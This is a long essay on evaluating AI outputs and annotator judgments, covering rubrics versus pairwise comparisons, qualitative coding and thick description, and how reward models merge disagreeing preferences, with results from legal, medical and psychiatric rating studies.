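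The lawyers may have been right to prefer longer answers. A legal memo that covers more exceptions may be both longer and better, and lengthening the weaker answers may have improved them. But this possibility weakens the experiment, because it is unclear which answer should have won. Even before the rewriting, the label "excellent" came from the prompt used to generate an answer, and no one had established that each answer deserved it. GPT-5.4 preferred the "excellent" answer to the "good" one in only 69 of 100 test pairs.

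The rubrics had weaknesses. When Yang and colleagues compared answers from different levels on individual criteria, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. One task's rubric had only two criteria. In a sample of five rubrics, most criteria matched the six qualities in the prompt, mainly completeness. When a criterion only requires a memo to mention a deadline, a careful discussion of the deadline scores the same as a bare mention. Better rubrics might have done much better, so the result is evidence against these rubrics more than against rubrics in general.

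Penalties for errors and irrelevant material mattered most when GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics. Its average for points earned rose from 9.4 for intermediate answers to 9.9 for good and 10.3 for excellent ones, but its average penalty also rose, from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0, which left totals of 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. Ignoring the penalties increased the share of tasks on which excellent answers outscored intermediate ones from 37% to 83%, but made little difference to the lawyers' scores.

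The most experienced lawyers benefited least from comparisons. Among those with at least 20 years' experience, the intended answer won 55.7% of comparisons and 50.6% of rubric contests, a gap of 5 points, compared with 19 points among lawyers with four to seven years. One might expect the opposite if tacit knowledge explained the advantage of comparisons, so the pattern fits better with Yang and colleagues' other suggestion, that comparing two answers is easier than scoring one. But the senior group had only seven lawyers, and they may have had a different idea of excellence from the one in the prompt.

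Yang and colleagues don't recommend giving up rubrics, because a comparison doesn't show why the preferred answer won.

### Criteria that appear during grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shreya Shankar and colleagues described another difficulty with writing criteria first. They had nine developers use EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks of model outputs. The developers needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they changed those criteria as they graded, which the researchers called criteria drift. Some criteria seemed to depend on the outputs a developer had seen, so nobody could have written them in advance.

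Education researchers had noticed something similar much earlier. Sadler cites a 1968 book on teaching without grades that recommended letting the important features of a work "rise to the surface of their own accord". Because of criteria drift, a developer may have to regrade the first outputs using the final criteria. A new model that makes different mistakes may also need a new rubric.

Some later methods deliberately build criteria from outputs. Chen and colleagues describe rubrics that researchers draw from a model's past failures or from differences between candidate replies. Yang and colleagues point to work that derives rubrics from pairwise comparisons, in one case while the model is still training. These methods let people react to outputs before putting their criteria into words, but someone who already prefers one reply can easily write criteria that justify the choice.

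### What good written criteria can do

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had experts write criteria from the user's request, without seeing the replies. Two annotators independently drafted each rubric, and a senior reviewer merged the drafts into 2 to 10 yes-or-no questions. The benchmark has 1,147 pairs of replies and uses existing human preferences as the right answers. Zhang and colleagues selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse reply was much longer, better formatted or more confident.

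Two people then judged 100 of the pairs. Their choices matched the existing preferences 92.0% of the time with the human-written rubrics, but only 61.0% of the time with rubrics written by Google's Gemini. When Gemini did the judging, its choices matched 83.0% of the time with the human-written rubrics and 54.0% with its own, so who wrote the rubric mattered more than who applied it.

One user asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The human rubric required a reply to notice that the interest rate was missing and ask for it. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so a reply that made up a rate of 3% passed and one that asked for the rate failed. Another user wanted code that would convert every possible database query from one language to another. The human rubric rewarded replies that admitted this was unrealistic, while the model's rubric called for particular software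 libraries. In both cases, the experts anticipated an important quality without having seen either reply. Sadler's argument might suggest that this is harder than it is.

Every person in the experiment judged with a rubric, so the 92.0% doesn't show that people judge better with one than without. LLM judges were tested both ways, and human-written criteria helped them a lot. Gemini 3 Flash chose the preferred reply 56.4% of the time with no rubric, 58.0% with its own and 85.3% with a human-written one. Some of that gain may come from the choice of pairs, since Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs that would mislead a judge relying on general impressions.

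A judge may not follow the criteria, even when they are good. In one case, the rubric required a complete piece of replacement code. The LLM judge noted that one reply didn't include it, but chose that reply anyway because its explanation was better. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no criteria favor what people can verify over nuance, and may suit creative writing less well.

### Which work suits which format?

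The two benchmarks seem to favor opposite formats, but length may explain much of the conflict. Among the legal answers, the longer one was nearly always the intended winner, so a preference for length raised the scores for comparisons. Zhang and colleagues deliberately included pairs in which the longer reply was worse, where the same preference would lower the scores. When Yang and colleagues reversed the lengths of the legal answers, the lawyers' comparisons also fell below 50%.

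Rubrics are the better choice when an expert can say beforehand what a good answer must include or avoid. The clearest example is safety, where Gemini 3 Flash scored 25.3% on the safety pairs with its own criteria and 91.3% with human ones, which specified when a reply should be a refusal. Rubrics also suit technical work with known requirements and any setting where someone has to explain a score.

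Direct comparisons make more sense than written criteria when most answers would pass the same checks but differ in how well they handle the subject, as with legal memos, essays and probably fiction. They are most useful for ranking, but only if a developer can collect many judgments per item and prevent answer length from deciding the result.

A developer can also combine written criteria with direct comparisons. The people who tested RubricBench used written criteria to guide their choice between two replies, and Yang and colleagues suggest trying the same with lawyers. For a legal memo, a developer could first check the few points that an answer must get right, then have several lawyers compare the answers that pass.

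## What do qualitative researchers say is lost when judgments are coded?

Qualitative researchers, who work with interviews, field notes and documents, sorted other people's words into categories long before AI developers did. They call this coding and have argued for decades about what is lost when they do it.

Researchers who code interviews label passages of the transcripts with short descriptions called codes. Some invent the codes as they read. Others start from a codebook, which defines each code and explains when to use it, and have several coders apply it. McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019) point out in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research* that researchers use the word "coding" for both activities. Applying a codebook is close to what an annotator does with a rubric, while inventing codes is closer to writing the rubric.

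### Two opposite opinions with the same codes

Suppose a researcher interviews annotators about their ratings of a chatbot's housing advice. A tenant had asked what to do about the state of his flat, and the chatbot told him to report the landlord. One annotator explains her low rating: "It's right about the law. But my cousin reported her landlord and she was out by Christmas. If he's got somewhere else to go, fine, report him. He never said."

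A coder applies this codebook:

| Code | Use it when the annotator | This passage |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | discusses whether the reply is correct | yes |
| Personal experience | mentions something that happened to them or someone close | yes |
| Harm | fears that the advice could hurt someone | yes |
| Missing information | wants a detail that the user left out | yes |
| Tone | discusses how the reply sounds | no |

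These codes let the researcher count how many annotators worried about harm, find everything they said about it, and check whether people who mention personal experience give lower ratings. With 40 interviews, few people could do this reliably from memory.

But the codes drop the connections between the topics. The annotator fears harm because her cousin was evicted, and only if the tenant has nowhere else to go. A second annotator, who also gave a low rating, says, "That law changed last year. My brother's a landlord, and one false report nearly finished him. What's actually wrong with the flat?" His comment gets the same four codes, although he is worried about the landlord and thinks the reply is wrong about the law.

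The researcher could separate the two opinions by splitting "accuracy" into "correct" and "incorrect", and "harm" into "harm to the tenant" and "harm to the landlord". The first annotator's condition about having somewhere else to go would need another code. If the researcher keeps adding codes, each one eventually fits only one passage, and counting them is no longer useful.

Many codebooks also have an "other" code for whatever is left over. Star (2010), in *Residual Categories*, notes that most opinion surveys include at least one category like this, such as "none of the above" or "not applicable". This kind of category records that an answer didn't fit, but not why.

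Qualitative researchers normally keep the transcript, so anyone who doubts a code can check it against what the person said. AI developers can't do this for most ratings and comparisons, because nobody asked the annotators to explain them.

### The wink and the twitch

Going back to the transcript helps only if the reader can tell what the speaker meant. The anthropologist Geertz (1973) illustrates this difficulty in *The Interpretation of Cultures* with an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Two boys rapidly close their right eyes, one because of a twitch and the other to wink at a friend. A third boy makes the same movement to mock the wink, and might practice it at home in front of a mirror.

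A camera would record the same movement whether a boy was twitching, winking or rehearsing a parody of a friend's wink. Ryle called a report of the movement alone a thin description. A thick description says which of these the boy is doing. To tell a wink from a twitch, an observer needs to know that people in this community use a closed eye as a secret signal, and who the boy is signaling to, which more detail about the eyelid wouldn't show.

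Geertz's example is a story about events in 1912, which an informant told him in Morocco in 1968. Robbers from a tribe in revolt against the French attacked a Jewish trader named Cohen and killed two of his visitors. Under a traditional trade pact, Cohen and an allied sheikh seized the tribe's herds and negotiated 500 sheep in damages. When Cohen drove them home, the French accused him of spying for the rebels, imprisoned him and took the sheep. An official could have accurately recorded "500 sheep" without understanding that Cohen was collecting compensation.

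A rating of 2 out of 5 is ambiguous in the same way. The annotator may have spotted an error, taken offense or, as with the twitch, hit the wrong key by accident.

It is less clear how to make such a record thicker. In *A confusion of tongues*, Descombes (2002) argues that Ryle and Geertz meant different things by "thick description". For Ryle, it is a thin description with added information about how someone did something, whereas for Geertz, the anthropologist never has a thin description to begin with, only other people's interpretations. If Ryle is right, developers could improve a rating by adding fields for the annotator's reason and any conditions. Those fields would also help if Geertz is right, but somebody would still have to interpret what the annotator wrote in them.

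Geertz also complained that interpretive work like his own tends to escape systematic assessment, because readers either see the point of an interpretation or they don't. He thought this unacceptable in a field that calls itself a science, but admitted that anthropologists barely had the terms to do better. He rejected coherence as the main test, since there is "nothing so coherent as a paranoid's delusion or a swindler's story". A thick description can therefore be detailed, convincing and wrong, and errors in it are harder to catch than errors in a score.

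### Making unlike things comparable

In *Commensuration as a Social Process*, the sociologists Espeland and Stevens (1998) define commensuration as comparing different entities according to a common metric. In *What's New with Numbers?*, Mennicken and Espeland (2019) describe a software developer who did this to his own reading when he reported that he had read 21,687 pages in 2017. The total lets him compare one year with another, but a page of poetry counts the same as a page of a thriller.

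HealthBench does something similar when it averages scores for replies about very different medical problems. Averaging turns differences in kind into differences in amount, so a model's good answers about one illness can offset its bad answers about another.

Commensuration can also do things that thick description can't. Mennicken and Espeland list three questions that calculation helps answer: how many, how valuable, and what to expect. Governments need these answers to run a census or plan a budget. Numbers can also help people hold the powerful to account. When Cicero prosecuted the Roman governor Verres for corruption in 70 BC, he used figures to argue that Verres had made indecent profits from collecting taxes. Mennicken and Espeland add that Cicero's calculations were suspect, so the example also shows that figures can be persuasive even when they are unreliable.

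Espeland and Stevens also discuss what is at stake when people call something incommensurable, refusing to put it on the common scale. A rubric veto, like the one for stroke replies that never mention an ambulance, is a limited refusal of this kind.

Before anyone can count things, someone has to decide which ones to treat as the same. In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) studied classifications including the international list of diseases, a catalog of nursing work and the racial categories of apartheid South Africa. They argue that every category favors some point of view and silences another. For example, a rubric for housing advice that rewards legal accuracy but omits eviction favors a lawyer's view of the problem over that of an annotator whose cousin was evicted.

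In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star call this effect of classification inescapable and "not bad, but dangerous". They don't conclude that people should stop classifying. Leaving a category out can also silence people. If a hospital's records have no entry for comforting a frightened patient, a manager who plans staffing from those records may assume it takes no time.

### Should two coders agree?

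Researchers who use a codebook often have two people code the same passages separately, then calculate their agreement, or intercoder reliability, usually with kappa or alpha. *The use of intercoder reliability in qualitative interview data analysis* raises the underlying question of whether two researchers should find the same themes in an interview or produce different accounts of it.

The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke say that agreement between coders is the wrong test for their own method, reflexive thematic analysis. They hold that researchers develop themes by combining what people said with their own knowledge and experience, rather than finding themes already present in the transcript. Two good researchers may well produce different themes, and high agreement may show only that the coders had the same training.

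Their strongest argument is that a team that has to report high agreement has a reason to drop codes that are hard to agree on, even important ones. In the housing interviews, two coders would easily agree on whether someone mentions a relative. They would agree less often on whether the first annotator believes that legal rights don't protect people like her cousin, which is probably the more important finding.

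Cliodhna O'Connor and Helene Joffe, also psychologists, defend calculating agreement between coders in *Intercoder Reliability in Qualitative Research* (2020). They argue that it makes coding more systematic, more transparent and easier to communicate, and that it gets research teams to discuss how they read the data. Researchers can accept this without believing in a single true reading. If one researcher reports that tenants distrust the law, and a colleague with the transcripts and the definition can't find that distrust, readers have good reason to wonder whether it was there.

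Using several coders doesn't guarantee validity, though many researchers assume it helps by limiting subjectivity, as Halpin (2025) observes in *Navigating Consensus in Team-Based Qualitative Research*. A research assistant may defer to a professor, so a team that wants to know whether its definitions are clear should measure agreement before the coders discuss their answers.

McDonald and colleagues try to settle when it makes sense to calculate intercoder reliability. They reviewed 251 qualitative papers published from 2016 to 2018 at two leading conferences on how people use computers. About one in nine reported intercoder reliability. Ten of the 27 papers that mentioned a codebook reported it, but none of the 13 that described their method as ethnographic did.

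McDonald and colleagues recommend checking agreement between coders when they divide up a large dataset, when the codes are fixed in advance, when the results depend on counting, or when other researchers may want to repeat the work. Checking agreement clearly suits one study in their review, which sorted tweets about rumors into five categories, including "affirm" and "deny". It makes less sense when codes are only a step toward a theory, when one researcher has spent years in the field, or when participants interpret their own data. They also warn that demanding agreement can push aside the views of marginalized people.

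Much of the dispute arises because the two sides have different tasks in mind. Physicians who check responses against HealthBench criteria split up a large dataset, use fixed criteria and produce numbers for others to compare, so developers should measure their agreement. Braun and Clarke's objection applies better to the earlier stage, when experts decide which criteria belong in a rubric. If one physician wants a reply to warn about side effects and another thinks the warning would scare patients off a drug they need, a developer will learn more by asking them why they disagree than by dropping the criterion because agreement is low.

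But if different readings are acceptable, as Braun and Clarke argue, developers need some other way to tell a thoughtful annotator from a careless one.

### Are numbers the wrong format?

In *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) apply Geertz's argument to AI. They say that large systems such as social media platforms, schools and hospitals can process little except thin descriptions. A hospital tracks how long patients stay and how many come back, but these figures may miss whether a patient can return to work or family life. Kommers and colleagues argue that a better metric won't solve this, because numbers are the wrong format for representing what people find meaningful.

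One of their examples is the thumbs-up, which many chatbots use as a feedback button. It signals approval in Western countries but can express contempt in parts of the Middle East and Africa.

They also distinguish between asking what something is and asking how much of it there is. A rating records only how much. If both annotators in the housing example give the reply a 2, their ratings show the same amount of disapproval, although the annotators disapprove of different things.

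They propose having language models write a codebook for each situation and then apply it, with professional coders checking a sample. In their example, a code is a paragraph about how people use punctuation when they are enraged, and each social media post is scored from 0 to 3 for how strongly it shows this. The approach resembles *CARMO*, which writes new criteria for every prompt. The categories should fit better, but the result is still a number from 0 to 3. And if every situation has its own codebook, a 2 in one can't simply be compared with a 2 in another, so developers would lose some of what made scores useful.

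*Meaning Is Not A Metric* is a position paper and doesn't test the proposal. Its claim that all metrics will eventually fail as proxies is also hard to reconcile with the success of simple formulas in hiring.

Kommers and colleagues discuss several objections themselves. A government could use automated interpretation to police what citizens think. A language model might also apply one culture's reading everywhere while appearing sensitive to context, which would make the standardization harder to notice. This second risk seems especially serious for feedback, because readers may trust a fluent paragraph about what an annotator "really meant" more than they should, while a five-point scale is obviously crude.

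### Asking annotators about their own perspective

A developer can ask the annotators for the context instead of having a model supply it. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Label from Somewhere*, with a method they call reflexive annotating. It adapts a practice from social research in which researchers examine how their own background shapes their conclusions.

Thirty crowd workers took part in the study. They first named their ethnicity, gender and ability, and noted how these had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of two short texts, a job advertisement for a secretary and an advertisement for a beauty product. Both texts contained questionable passages by design. Next, the workers highlighted the passages that had seemed fair or unfair, tagged them with the relevant parts of their background, and wrote brief explanations. Five of the workers also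 gave one-hour interviews.

The explanations contained information that demographic fields would not have captured. One Black woman objected to the job advertisement as a woman, because it mentioned a male-dominated executive team, and to the beauty advertisement as a Black person, because she thought it presented darker skin as inferior. Her demographic fields would have been the same for both ratings. Another worker added their own category, "feminist". A man who had never faced discrimination in hiring said he could imagine how it would feel to be turned down because an employer wanted only women.

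Two women reacted in opposite ways to the beauty advertisement's promise of "flawless fairness". A Black woman wrote that it made her feel good, because she was unhappy with her skin. A white woman took it to mean that she wasn't pretty enough for society. A developer predicting their reactions from ethnicity alone might easily have guessed the reverse.

Some workers also reconsidered their ratings. One had called the job advertisement "very fair", but while explaining her rating she noticed that its requirement for native English speakers could exclude bilingual people who speak English perfectly. An ordinary rating form would have recorded only her first opinion.

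But written reasons can be unclear too. One worker highlighted the word "exclusive" and wrote only "The use of the word exclusive", which could be praise or criticism. Another described how luxury products exclude people on low incomes, then tagged the passage with her gender. A third said in an interview that she hadn't mentioned her approval of something because she thought it was obvious.

One man's entire reflection was "Women". Arzberger and colleagues interpret very short answers like this as a choice to hold back from a demanding task, rather than as a misunderstanding. They could be right, but he might also have been in a hurry. Two of the researchers coded all the material separately but, following Braun and Clarke, didn't calculate how often they agreed, so readers can't tell how often one saw deliberate withdrawal where the other saw confusion. O'Connor and Joffe's argument seems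 stronger in cases like this.

The method is slow. Workers took an average of 32 minutes, with a range from 10 to 67, to produce two ratings each. That is about £4.80 per worker at the study's rate of £9 an hour. The whole group spent 16 hours producing 60 ratings. The cost per rating would fall if each worker judged more texts after the introductory exercises, but it would still be far higher than for a rating made with a quick click.

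The method can also be upsetting. One man said that remembering how he had tried to fit in as a child was "a little bit emotional". A white woman felt guilty when she thought about her privilege. Another worker was uncomfortable giving personal information until she felt sure the platform wouldn't share it. Her worry was reasonable, since several personal details together can identify someone even without a name. Arzberger and colleagues suggest using the method only for high-stakes or morally complicated judgments.

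The study used thirty mostly English-speaking workers and two texts, which is enough to show that such reasons exist but not how common they are. It had no comparison group that rated the texts without doing the exercises, so it is hard to say how much the exercises changed anyone's judgment. Arzberger and colleagues also didn't train a model on the explanations, so we don't know whether the extra information would improve one.

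A deeper problem is that the workers rated by intuition first and explained their ratings afterward. People are often bad at explaining their intuitive judgments. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to pick the pair on the far right, but they explained their choice by its quality and never mentioned its position.

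The form may also have suggested the answers. Workers had just spent time thinking about their ethnicity, gender and ability when they reached the question "How did my social identity shape this perception?" Someone who disliked the beauty advertisement only because its promise was unbelievable would still have been asked about identity.

Researchers could test whether the explanations are accurate by changing the texts. If they removed the native-speaker requirement from the job advertisement, workers who said the requirement made it unfair should rate the new version as fairer, while workers who objected to something else should barely change their ratings.

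## What is lost when the labels of annotators who disagree are merged?

Suppose three annotators rate one reply 3, 3 and 3 on a seven-point scale, and another reply 1, 1 and 7. Everyone finds the first reply mediocre, but the second gets the highest possible score from one annotator and the lowest from the other two, who may have spotted a dangerous mistake. Both replies average 3, so the average hides this disagreement.

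A majority vote does not record how much each person gains or loses. Suppose 60% of people gain 1 point from answer A instead of answer B, while the other 40% lose 10. A wins the vote, but people lose an average of 3.4 points from that choice (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4).

Averages and majority votes both aggregate several annotators' labels, merging them into one. Many preference datasets have only one label per item, but a reward model trained on them still aggregates, because it gives each reply a single score that merges the opinions of everyone who judged similar replies.

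### How does a reward model merge opinions?

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences an annotator's choice but isn't available to the reward model. It could be the annotator's income, the instructions they received or, in the earlier toast example, the date of the wedding.

In their example, a company trains a chatbot for college applicants on its users' feedback. Most of the users come from richer families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This benefits the majority slightly but does much more harm to the students who need the grant.

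Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training, the usual method for comparisons, merges such opinions by a voting rule called the Borda count:

Borda count of a reply = average share of people who prefer it to each other reply

The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of replies is equally common. With only two replies, the Borda count is just a majority vote. With more, it can favor a reply that few people want most. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three equally large groups of users, who value summaries of different lengths as follows:

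| | First group | Second group | Third group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

If people always pick the summary they value more, the medium summary beats the short one in the first and third groups and beats the long one in the second and third. It wins 67% of its comparisons, while the short and long ones each win 42%. The reward model therefore ranks the medium summary first, although it has the lowest average value and the only people who like it best barely care which summary they get. In the original example, people sometimes pick the summary they value less, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. The medium summary then wins only 50.3% of its comparisons but still ranks first.

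The result also depends on which replies are in the dataset. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two groups of equal size have different favorites, and a third reply is nobody's favorite. One group's favorite ranks first when the third reply makes up 2% of the data, and the other group's ranks first when it makes up 4%, even though nobody's preferences have changed. More data of the same kind wouldn't fix this.

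No training method can always recover the average benefit from anonymous choices alone. If the 40% in the opening example lost 0.1 points instead of 10, A would be the better answer on average, but everyone would make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this in general, and Shirali and colleagues extend the result to people who choose inconsistently.

Merging does no such damage when disagreement is just random error. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if the hidden context adds the same kind of noise to every reply, training still ranks the replies by average benefit. The damage occurs when a particular reply matters far more to some people than to others, as with the grant. Even then, the Borda count has the advantage of giving less weight to extreme preferences. An average can let a few people with very strong opinions outweigh everyone else, which Siththaranjan and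 colleagues warn could be dangerous.

### What does a range of scores add?

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training the reward model to give each reply a range of possible scores instead of a single score. In one version, the model produces an average and a standard deviation. The averages for the two replies at the start would both be 3, but the standard deviations would be 0 and about 2.8. The spread is meant to reflect disagreement, so it should remain no matter how much data the developer collects.

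They tested this on a public dataset from Anthropic. For half the comparisons, annotators had picked the more helpful and honest reply, and for the other half the more harmless one. The reward model didn't see which question the annotators had answered. The researchers then gave it pairs of replies to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful, and counted how often it scored the harmful reply higher. They also checked how often it agreed with annotators about which reply to an ordinary prompt was more helpful:

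| Reward model | Preferred the harmful reply | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| One score, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, both, using the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from ranking each reply by the bottom 1% of its range, which penalizes replies that are helpful by one standard and harmful by the other. The range by itself did not help. This penalty makes sense for jailbreaks, but it could also suppress any reply that a small group strongly dislikes. The range shows that people disagree about a reply, but not who disagrees or why. The researchers tested only the reward models' choices and didn't train a chatbot on the new scores.

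### What happened when three psychiatrists used the same rubric?

Anthropic's annotators disagreed partly because they were answering two different questions. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts agree when they answer the same question with the same rubric. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 replies to invented messages about mental health problems, including suicidal thoughts, psychosis, addiction and eating disorders. Four language models wrote 90 replies each.

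The psychiatrists scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, with a written description of each level. Beforehand, they spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales, rating practice replies and discussing their differences. The table gives the intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rater, Krippendorff's alpha and each psychiatrist's average score:

| Factor | ICC | Alpha | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
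| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

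Every factor had an ICC below 0.40, which is poor by a common rule of thumb. Averaging all three psychiatrists' scores raised the ICCs to between 0.22 and 0.56.

The psychiatrists agreed least about boundaries, meaning whether a reply makes the model's limits clear and recommends professional help when needed. Psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies (92%), including 163 of the 170 that Psychiatrist A gave a 4.

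The researchers then interviewed each psychiatrist and found three different outlooks. A first considered whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally accepted replies that avoided harm. B worried that a safe but cold reply would make the user close the chat and not try again. C paid most attention to users' cultures and circumstances. Because a chatbot has so little information about these, C wanted it to remind users explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

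Jafari and colleagues argue that when psychiatrists disagree, the average of their ratings reflects nobody's clinical judgment. If psychiatrist A gives a reply 4 for boundaries and psychiatrist C gives it 2, the average is 3. In the rubric, a 3 means the reply contains a partial disclaimer but is still mildly over-directive, which neither psychiatrist thought.

They call the conflict over boundaries irreducible, but the rubric may have caused part of it. A score of 4 requires both a clear statement of the model's role and a recommendation to seek professional care when warranted. A score of 2 is for a reply that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. A reply that sends the user to a doctor, diagnoses nothing and never mentions being an AI fits neither description. Psychiatrist A apparently gave such replies credit for the referral, while psychiatrist C marked them down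 for the missing disclaimer. If the form had included separate questions about the disclaimer and the referral, the two psychiatrists might have given the same answers. They would still have disagreed about how much a disclaimer matters, but the record would have shown that this was the issue.

Replies about suicide were among those the psychiatrists disagreed on most, though they disagreed slightly more on replies about hallucinations. Their ratings of the suicide replies were an average of 0.60 points from their shared mean, compared with 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically clear, but it is only about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale.

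### How much can three psychiatrists show?

Ratings from three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, can show that experts sometimes disagree this much, but not how often they do. None of the three rated the same reply twice, so it is unknown how much of the disagreement came from individual psychiatrists being inconsistent.

A low ICC can also mean that the replies barely differed. If nearly all replies are safe, the ICC will be low even when raters give similar scores. In the rubric, a 5 for severity means "no foreseeable harm", and C's averages on the two harm factors were above 4.7. The low reliability for harm may therefore partly reflect a shortage of harmful replies.

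The researchers seem to have read that scale backwards when they interpreted C's scores. They say C saw the most potential harm, but by their own rubric C saw the least. This weakens their claim that C was consistently the strictest of the three.

A constant gap between lenient and strict raters could by itself explain the negative alpha for boundaries. Jafari and colleagues take the negative value to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others scored it low. However, the ICC for boundaries was slightly above zero, which suggests that the psychiatrists' scores rose and fell together a little.

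### Does HealthBench show the opposite?

Borgohain and Mariathas had far more data on HealthBench and found little sign that some physicians were stricter than others. Physicians marked each criterion as met or not met. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8% of the variation in these marks, and differences between physicians accounted for 2.4%. The remaining 81.8% was at the level of the case, meaning one criterion applied to one reply. Removing the votes of seven physicians with unusual marking patterns changed the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

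But the 2.4% measures only how much physicians differ in overall generosity. Suppose two physicians judge five cautious replies and five warm ones. One passes only the cautious replies and the other only the warm ones. They disagree about all ten, but each passes five, so the physician's identity explains none of the variation. Their different preferences would appear in the case-level figure instead.

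The 81.8% also includes real differences between replies, since some meet a criterion and others don't. The rate at which physicians disagreed gives a rough estimate of how much these differences contribute. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so two physicians marking at random at that rate would disagree 35% of the time (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). They actually disagreed on about 22.5% of cases, 36% less often than chance, so about 36% of the variation is common to both physicians. The criterion accounts for 16 points of that, which leaves roughly 20 for the replies. The other 60 or so points of the 81.8% must come from physicians reacting differently to the same reply, or from individual physicians being inconsistent. The data can't separate these two because, as in the psychiatrist study, nobody judged the same item twice.

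The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. In both, experts often disagreed about particular replies. Consistent differences in strictness between raters were large among the psychiatrists and small among the HealthBench physicians, but the studies' designs could explain this. The three psychiatrists all gave broad scores to the same replies, and with so few raters, one unusual rater has a large effect. HealthBench had 186 physicians, usually two per case, and each answered a yes-or-no question about a written criterion, which leaves less room for personal standards.

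The earlier finding about missing context offers a clue about the causes. It comes from a separate exercise in which physicians tagged users' questions by the kind of uncertainty they involved:

| Type of question | Cases with disagreement | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% | |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% | 2.55 |

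An odds ratio of 1 means no difference from the questions without uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for medical ambiguity runs from 0.82 to 1.25, so a large effect is unlikely. The tags together explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

The result for medical ambiguity doesn't necessarily contradict Jafari and colleagues, who think experts disagree on principle. Physicians who know that the evidence on a treatment is unclear can still agree that a reply should say so. The tags also don't measure disagreement about what a chatbot's role should be, the question that divided A and C.

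Missing context may have divided the psychiatrists too. B pointed out that the same reply could be perfect for one patient and harmful for another, and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do." Some of the apparent clash between clinical philosophies could therefore come from psychiatrists picturing different patients. Researchers could test this by adding the user's age, history and living situation to each message and checking whether the ratings move closer together.

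### When is disagreement an error?

Whether a developer should try to remove disagreement depends on what the labels are for. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two approaches in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In descriptive annotation, a developer asks annotators for their own beliefs, as in a survey. In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply a single belief that the developer has written into the guidelines.

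To compare the approaches, they had 60 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group of 20 gave their personal opinion. A second group applied detailed guidelines, and a third got only a short definition of hate speech:

| Instructions | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

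Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two annotators. The people in the third group, who were given the short definition, seem to have fallen back on their own opinions, since they agreed no better than the first group and disagreed about similar posts. Many annotation projects resemble this third group, and their labels are neither a consistent application of one policy nor a proper survey of opinion.

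In prescriptive annotation, a disagreement means that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear, and the developer should fix the problem. In descriptive annotation, a disagreement may be what the developer was looking for, but it may also be a slip or an answer from someone with no real opinion. Telling these apart is difficult, and so is getting a representative sample. Röttger and colleagues mention a study that collected opinions on toxic language from 641 people, but on only 15 examples.

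The distinction weakens one argument in the psychiatrist study. Jafari and colleagues say that settling the dispute over boundaries would require one expert to abandon a clinical philosophy. That is true in descriptive annotation, but a company could decide that its chatbot must always identify itself as an AI, and A could check for that without believing it is necessary.

Somebody would still have to choose the rule, and there isn't always a medical answer. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), which tests a narrower rubric on suicide risk, points out that there are no universal guidelines yet for what chatbots must do when a user may be suicidal.

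### What gives annotators' judgments their weight?

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) gives three possible reasons for a developer to follow annotators' judgments. Annotators may be an extension of the developer, applying its preferences to cases it has no time to judge. They may provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may have some authority to decide because they represent the public.

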